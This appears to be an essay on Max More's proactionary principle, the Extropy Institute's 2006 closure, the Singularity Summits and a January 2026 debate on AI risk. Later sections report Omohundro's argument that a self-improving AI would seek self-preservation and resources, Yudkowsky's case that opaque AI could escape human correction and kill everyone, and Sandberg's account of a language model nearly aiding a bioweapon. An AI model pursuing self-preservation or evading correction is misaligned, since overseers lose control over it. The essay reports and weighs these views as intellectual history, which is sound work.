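More made six objections to the precautionary principle. He argued that its supporters assume the worst about a technology, overlook established dangers such as infection and famine, treat regulation as harmless, favour nature over people, and make innovators prove that their technology is safe. His sixth objection was that the principle departs from the common law, which holds people liable for the harm they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable it was, whereas a precautionary rule stops them before they act, without a court ruling.

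He later put a number on the harm that regulation can do. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that makes people poorer will also shorten some lives. More (2010), in *Perils, Part 4*, cites an estimate of one extra death for every $7.25 million of regulatory costs. At that rate, a rule that costs $10 billion a year kills almost 1,400 people a year, and has to save more than that to be worthwhile. The exact figure is doubtful, as More admits, but a regulator who ignores these deaths clearly leaves out part of the harm.

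Most of More's objections work only against strong versions of the precautionary principle. He knew that versions differed and quoted the Rio text, but he also offered an "alternative formulation" that forbids all new technology until someone proves it harmless, without naming anyone who held it. His chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) quotes a strict version from "Precautionary principle stifles discovery", a letter in *Nature* by Søren Holm and John Harris, who were also critics of the principle.

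More argues in the chapter that the precautionary principle, taken literally, would have prevented aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin. He also asks how it can guide people's decisions if they don't take it literally. That question is fair, because a government following the Rio text could have allowed aeroplanes and required inspections, but the text doesn't settle how many inspections are enough.

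### The later versions

By November 2005 More was halfway through a book about the principle, and he asked the email list to comment on an "almost-final version". *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005) has ten rules. Under the new ones, decision-makers should listen to everyone affected, keep their methods simple, let people make their own tradeoffs where possible, and set a date for reviewing the decision. The biggest change in any version was to the opening. In 2004 the duties applied when somebody proposed a restriction, but now they also applied to people deciding whether to develop or release a technology.

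The programmer Hal Finney liked the new version, but in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) he criticized some of its advice as "inside" forecasting, in which people imagine scenarios and judge which are probable. The alternative is to look at how similar cases turned out. More's 2013 chapter recommends that method, under the name "reference-class forecasting", though he doesn't credit Finney.

In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, More (2008) kept the ten rules and added a slogan: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." He dropped the priority of people over other species, though human health still came before the environment. Restrictions now had to be as narrow as possible while still working, and reviews had to come soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action". By 2013 he had cut the rules to five, with the burden of proof in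 a preamble, and added that whoever causes harm should pay for it quickly. The book seems never to have been published, but his 2010 blog posts refer to "the chapter" and were probably part of it.

### Chlorine in Peru

More's most striking example is a cholera epidemic in Peru. In his account, environmental activists spent the late 1980s telling water authorities that chlorinated drinking water causes cancer. Peruvian officials in a budget crisis found this a "handy excuse" to stop chlorinating in many places. Cholera returned in 1991, making 800,000 people ill in Peru and killing 6,000. It then spread to neighbouring countries, and at least 11,000 people died in all. More conceded that the water system was already deteriorating, but thought chlorine would probably have prevented the epidemic from starting.

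More's rules would have made this case easy to decide. The cancer risk was small and speculative, while cholera was a known, immediate and deadly threat. An official who had to estimate the harm from giving up chlorine would have seen the danger at once. The activists would also have had the burden of proof, and would have needed much better evidence.

However, the story is wrong. Five years before More's post, Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant (2005), in *The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru*, examined investigations from the cities of Iquitos and Trujillo and interviewed leading Peruvian researchers on infectious disease. They found that nobody had decided to stop chlorinating because of cancer fears. Chlorination outside Lima was already "limited at best", and the epidemic spread because of poor sanitation, inadequate treatment, and water pipes not properly separated from sewage. Joel Tickner is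 a long-standing advocate of precaution, so he had a reason to look for this result, but the evidence is specific and More does not address it, although his own second rule is to judge by science, not popular perception. The comparison between cancer and cholera is still sound as a hypothetical case, but a precautionary official could also have chosen chlorine, because contaminated water threatens health too.

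### The burden of proof and irreversible harm

More accused precautionists of shifting the burden of proof "illegitimately", yet he put it just as firmly on a technology's opponents. More (2010) defended this by pointing out that under a precautionary rule, activists can raise a question without evidence, and the inventor must then spend time and money answering it. Nobody can prove a technology completely safe, as he says, but it doesn't follow that the public should have to prove it dangerous, especially when the manufacturer has the test results. His 2013 rule on compensation helps where victims can identify the producer and the producer can afford to pay, but it would do little after an engineered epidemic.

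The futurist Jamais Cascio was unhappy with both principles and proposed a third in March 2006. According to the blog post *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), he wanted decisions to have "a strong bias towards the ability to step back". Like More, he took into account the benefits people lose by holding back. He suggested that companies design genetically modified crops that people could remove from the environment if something went wrong.

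A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a new crop has a 60% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 40% chance of doing permanent damage of 120. Releasing it now is worth 60 − 48 = 12 on average, which is better than never releasing it. If a year of trials would reveal which kind of crop it is, and the delay would reduce the benefits by 10, waiting is worth more, at 0.6 × 90 = 54. But if farmers could withdraw a harmful crop after a year, with damage of only 10, releasing it now would be worth 60 − 4 = 56, and there would be no reason to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point that when people cannot undo an action and expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own.

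More's rules allow for this, since they require people to consider every reasonable alternative and to give priority to irreversible effects. But he said little about how much extra weight those effects deserve. In 2010 he replied to precautionists that they never define irreversibility, that people can reverse most environmental changes at a cost, and that a permanent change may be trivial. These points are true, but none applies to harm that is both permanent and severe. He does not mention Cascio in the 2013 chapter. He came closest to Cascio's position with his 2008 change to the review rule, because a review helps only while people can still act on it.

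Cascio himself doubted whether reversal is always possible and whether anyone can predict the outcomes. The blogger added that companies rarely give up profitable products, that bans create black markets, and that armies never give up a weapon. These problems also apply to More's reviews.

More's priorities can also conflict. Econlib (2007) praised the principle for taking account of progress that people never see because someone prevented it. A reader replied that the priorities need the words "other things being equal", or they could be "dangerously misleading". In the case of climate change, much of the damage is distant, which lowers its priority, but much of it is also irreversible, which raises it. More does not explain how to weigh distance against irreversibility.

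Extinction is the hardest case for More's rules, because they give priority to "known and proven" threats and nobody can establish the risk of extinction from past examples. In 2013 he named three possible causes: a superintelligent AI that eliminates people, runaway nanomachines, and engineered viruses. He wanted people to discuss these risks without becoming obsessive, and warned that stopping progress "is itself risky". He argued that if some groups will try to make superbugs, others must develop ways to detect and defeat them even faster. Like Kurzweil in 2004, he suggested no equivalent defence against AI.

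Jerry Salyer, a conservative critic, had complained of this tendency in MercatorNet's *The quest for proactive evolution*, writing that transhumanists think the best way to meet the dangers of rapid change is to move faster. The superbug argument partly supports his complaint. But Salyer also attributed to the principle a passage about redesigning human sexuality that appears in none of More's versions.

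Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and Acting*, argued that the proactionary and precautionary principles are much more alike in policy-making than they first appear, and that people should use principles as guides without letting them dictate the decision. In Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013), *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's 'Knowing and Acting'*, Adam Briggle accepted that a person could be "a proactionary" but denied that any formula turns this outlook into policy. More had said something similar in 2008, writing that the exact wording mattered less than the ideas. Yet he criticised the precautionary principle for being vague, and his own is also vague, since officials who follow it still have to use their own judgement when a threat is distant but permanent.

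## Why the Institute closed in 2006, and what followed

On 3 May 2006 Natasha Vita-More told the Institute's email list that it was closing. In her letter, *ANNOUNCE* (Vita-More, 2006), she wrote that the Institute considered its mission "essentially completed" and that the board had voted unanimously to close it. She said its three original goals were to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, to encourage debate about improving the human condition, and to build a culture of activists who would take these ideas to the public. She cited the journal, the Principles of Extropy, the five conferences, the email lists, media appearances and the Vital Progress Summit as evidence of success.

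The website would become a "Library of Transhumanism, Extropy, and the Future". The board now wanted to focus on the Proactionary Principle, which Vita-More thought had more potential to help people than any of the Institute's other ideas. She hoped it would narrow the gap between conservatives and supporters of progress. Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* page reprints the letter under a line about "opening a window for a proactive future".

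The Institute clearly had a philosophy, which its members had argued about for fifteen years, but its record with the public was weaker. The 2004 summit was supposed to produce a policy statement and course materials, and apparently produced neither. If the Proactionary Principle was so promising, the Institute was well placed to promote it, with a board, a website and a mailing list. A completed mission explains why the Institute could close, but the letter doesn't explain why people starting a new campaign would give up the organisation they already had.

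Vita-More wrote that the board had considered "some factors", but she didn't name them and referred readers to a Strategic Plan 2006. According to Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes*, the plan aimed to promote the Proactionary Principle. More seems never to have published an explanation of his own, so the official reason comes from Vita-More and the board. When Freyermuth interviewed him at length later that year in *The Future Hasn't Started Yet*, they discussed smart drugs and the singularity but not the closure.

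### Money, members and a rival organisation

José Luis Cordeiro, who sat on the board, later added two reasons in *The Principles of Extropy*, an essay for the 25th anniversary of the idea. He wrote that the Institute had "little financial support" and was "too ahead of the times". He also repeated the official reason, so he evidently saw no conflict between them.

Older messages support his account of the money. In *META* (1999), More said he shared a member's frustration at the lack of progress. He explained that EXTRO 4 was taking all the time he had for the Institute, and hoped that foundations would pay for a book or some policy papers afterwards. In *ExI memberships* (October 2000), he replied to members who felt they were getting little for their dues. He told them that the Institute had once employed him but had not done so "for quite some time", and that he was changing how it worked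 because of its "extremely limited funds". By then he worked for ManyWorlds, a consultancy.

Volunteers were taking over the membership records and the website. More offered a free extra year of membership to any dissatisfied member who had not attended EXTRO 4, although the Institute could hardly spare the dues. He wanted a new era "that does not depend so much on me". EXTRO 5 followed eight months later and was the Institute's last in-person conference. All this happened at least five years before the closure, so it isn't evidence of what the board discussed in 2006. But a shortage of money and staff was probably part of the reason for closing, and would explain why the board preferred a campaign to an institution.

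The blog Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* said the announcement made official something that had already happened. Its author, who campaigned for longevity research, thought the chapter had effectively ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that the Institute would not try to expand as the Foresight Nanotech Institute had. At about the time the Proactionary Principle took shape, he had written privately to More and Vita-More that the Institute "has essentially achieved its original goals", and the board used very similar wording two years later.

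He thought this was a real success. A decade or two earlier, only small groups had discussed radical life extension, and other people had ridiculed it. Now it was on the evening news, and campaigners were raising money for research. He had come to the subject through the Institute's forums. His view is hard to reconcile with Cordeiro's "too ahead of the times", but both may be partly right. The public had become interested in longer lives, and donors were paying for research, but few seem to have wanted to pay for a general philosophy of progress.

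Transhumanists also had another organisation to join. The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, had a student chapter at Stanford by 2004. In January 2006 its executive director, James Hughes, defended it on the Extropians' list against the charge of being socialist. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) pointed out that the Extropy Institute was an affiliate and that More and Vita-More were honorary vice-chairs. He also cited two membership surveys. In 2003, 23% of members chose a libertarian label and 14% a socialist one, and in 2005 the figures were 22% and 17%. With liberals, greens and social democrats included, the left made up 35% in 2003 and 38% in 2005.

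These numbers disprove the charge, but they also show why some Extropians felt less at home there. In a comment on the Fight Aging! post, the writer Simon Young announced a rival society for transhumanists who rejected the Association's "Marxists". He claimed to have received more than a hundred supportive emails. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), a libertarian blog post, regretted the loss of an "intriguing and unique" libertarian organisation and put "victory" in quotation marks. The Association's growth probably made it easier to close the Institute, since members had somewhere else to go. But nobody who explained the closure gave this growth as a cause, and the two organisations were formally allies.

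The date of the closure is slightly uncertain too. The board had voted by 3 May 2006, but the biography on Live Forever Club's *Max More* page lists him as chairman until 2007. Perhaps the legal winding-up took until then, or the biography may be wrong. The Institute's public work ended with the letter, though the website stayed up as a library and the email list carried on.

### The Singularity Summits

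Ten days after the letter, on 13 May 2006, More spoke at the Singularity Summit at Stanford, a free event hosted by the university's Symbolic Systems Program. Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, helped to organise it. The press release Yudkowsky sent out, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), lists several people from the EXTRO programmes, including Kurzweil, Drexler, John Smart and Yudkowsky himself, along with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. The speakers were also to include Bill McKibben, whose call to end further progress Kurzweil had attacked in 2004. The Extropians had invited no such opponent to the Vital Progress Summit. McKibben was to appear from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

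The sponsors included the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. Funding was evidently available in 2006 for a public event about superintelligence, at least for one with a narrower subject and a university's support.

More asked that day whether people's emotional, social and ethical intelligence would keep up with their growing cognitive powers. He told Freyermuth afterwards that he was "a little bit of a Singularity skeptic". He expected technology to keep accelerating and superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he saw no single point at which everything would change. Someone from a few hundred years ago could not have imagined modern life, he said, yet would still recognise a lot of it. He thought many technologists overlooked the personal and institutional barriers to accepting new technology. Smart drugs had already disappointed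 him. Ten years earlier he had expected rapid progress, but now found that "the future has been very slow to arrive".

The second summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, drew about 600 people, four times as many as EXTRO 5. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, based on Vinge's unknowable future, Kurzweil's accelerating change and Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said the three support each other but none requires the others.

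Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He pointed out that world output had grown at a steady rate of about 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy wasn't rising any faster either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much better the products have become. His reply answers the objection for computers but not for life expectancy, which mattered a great deal to this audience.

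The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an argument that the EXTRO panels had lacked. He expected a self-improving AI to develop drives for efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. It would seek survival and resources even if it didn't value them for their own sake, because both help with almost any goal. This posed a problem for Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which the AI would want to survive only as a means to being friendly. If the programmers got friendliness slightly wrong, survival would be just as useful to the AI for pursuing the wrong goal. Omohundro proposed teaching AIs the best human values, such as love and compassion. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs with the values of the ancient Greeks would have vetoed a civilisation that abolished slavery and gave women rights.

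Peter Voss, a speaker who had been on the AI panel at EXTRO 3, said that AIs would "almost certainly" exist in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. Kurzweil, who also spoke, expected them before 2030. Voss was too early, because in 2017 no machine came close to human ability across the full range of tasks. Kurzweil's date now looks much more reasonable.

### More's essays of 2025

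More returned to the subject on his Substack newsletter with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. The June essay seems largely to repeat what he had told Vinge in 1998, that superintelligence would bring a surge rather than a sudden break. The brakes he describes are economic, organisational, legal and psychological. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity, for instance, because their owners had to reorganise the work. Software for sharing sales leads is of little use until salespeople trust one another enough to share them. More also doubts that running faster would be enough to make a human-level AI superintelligent. He thinks it would need new insights into intelligence.

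The title of the August essay recalls a remark in the 1998 exchange *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A reader quoted More as asking whether people could keep "AC" but avoid "IE and a PH". These apparently stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, which are close to Yudkowsky's three schools. In 1998 More had mainly argued that a sudden break was unlikely. By 2025 he was also asking whether people could prevent one, on the assumption that it might be worth preventing.

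Another reader doubted that progress was accelerating at all. American productivity had grown by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1% and 1.7% a year. In what appears to be his reply, More agreed that growth showed no sign of speeding up, even with AI, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend. This is a fair answer, because seventy years of steady growth can't refute a prediction of sudden change, though they do count against Kurzweil's smooth exponential.

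### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI online without a moderator. Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, held the event, and Voss introduced it. Vita-More's invitation, *AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025), described the speakers as "four longtime friends with different views".

Yudkowsky's position was the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, More asked him whether this applied only to current methods. Yudkowsky answered that any "black box", a system its makers train without understanding how it works inside, would lead to much the same result. Friendly AI was supposed to be a clean design that its makers understood, but the field had moved toward black boxes instead. Researchers are learning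 to read some of what happens inside these systems, which he compared to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

More did not see why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He asked why they would not make trade-offs or settle for "good enough". Yudkowsky replied that Bill Gates wants many things but still won't give you a billion dollars, and that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is as dangerous as an AI with one.

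The reply counters the idea that having many goals makes an AI kind, but the example supports the rest of his case less well. Gates doesn't give strangers a billion dollars, but he doesn't kill them for their property either, because laws restrain him and he depends on other people. More's hope is that AIs would be restrained in similar ways. This could work in the gradual, many-sided takeoff he has always expected, as long as people keep something to bargain with. If the AIs no longer need people and can ignore their laws, it is hard to see what would restrain them.

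Sandberg took a position between the two. He thought messy systems with unclear and changeable goals are like human brains. Nobody can prove them safe, but several imperfect layers of protection might be enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. He admitted that the layers would fail eventually. At EXTRO 5 Kurzweil had used computer viruses to show that defences can keep up, and Sandberg agreed that decentralised defenders had coped with viruses. But he thought nuclear weapons need central control, and that AI might lie somewhere between. His more immediate worry was malicious people. He described how close he had come to a bioweapon with a language model's help, and how this had alarmed a biosecurity researcher who had at first dismissed it.

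Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to what the machines prefer. The Human+ AI Project, which she runs, criticises Yudkowsky's metaphors for assuming rigid goals, leaving out feedback and oversight, and treating a possibility as inevitable. This is a good criticism of the word "everyone" in his title. But feedback and oversight help only while people can still correct the system, and Yudkowsky argues that they will lose that ability.

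Giulio Prisco, who is pro-AI and reviewed the debate for Mindplex, objected that people are black boxes too. Yudkowsky had partly answered this when he explained why he has some hope for making humans smarter. Many humans start out friendly, and he thinks others could check whether they stayed that way as their intelligence grew. He doesn't think a baby AI that says the right things gives the same assurance. He could imagine a hundred "extremely paranoid" people, copied into software, who would carefully modify one member of the group and watch what happened.

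In the meantime he wanted a treaty. Vita-More asked what would happen to countries that broke it, and he described the United States and China bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people assume, but warned that AI would get harder to monitor as it needed less hardware. More feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI, and he considered such a regime an existential threat in itself.

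More's other argument was that delay kills people, because everyone is dying of aging and a sufficiently advanced AI might cure it. About 60 million people die each year, perhaps two-thirds of them from causes linked to aging, so each year of delay could mean 40 million deaths, or half a percent of the eight billion people alive. If only those people count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, even if AI would otherwise have ended aging at once. More's argument therefore holds only if the risk is very small or delay does little to reduce it.

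More's doubts about current AI weaken the argument further. In the debate he said that language models were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. He acknowledged to Prisco, in *A conversation with Max More*, that AI was helping with mathematical proofs, which counts against his claim about novelty. But he did not expect language models to lead to superintelligence or solve aging in the near future, and he said that regulation and culture slow the spread of most technologies. If he is right, pausing the development of these models would cause few of the deaths he worries about. He still recommends cryonics as a "Plan A", because a cure for aging may come too late for his generation.
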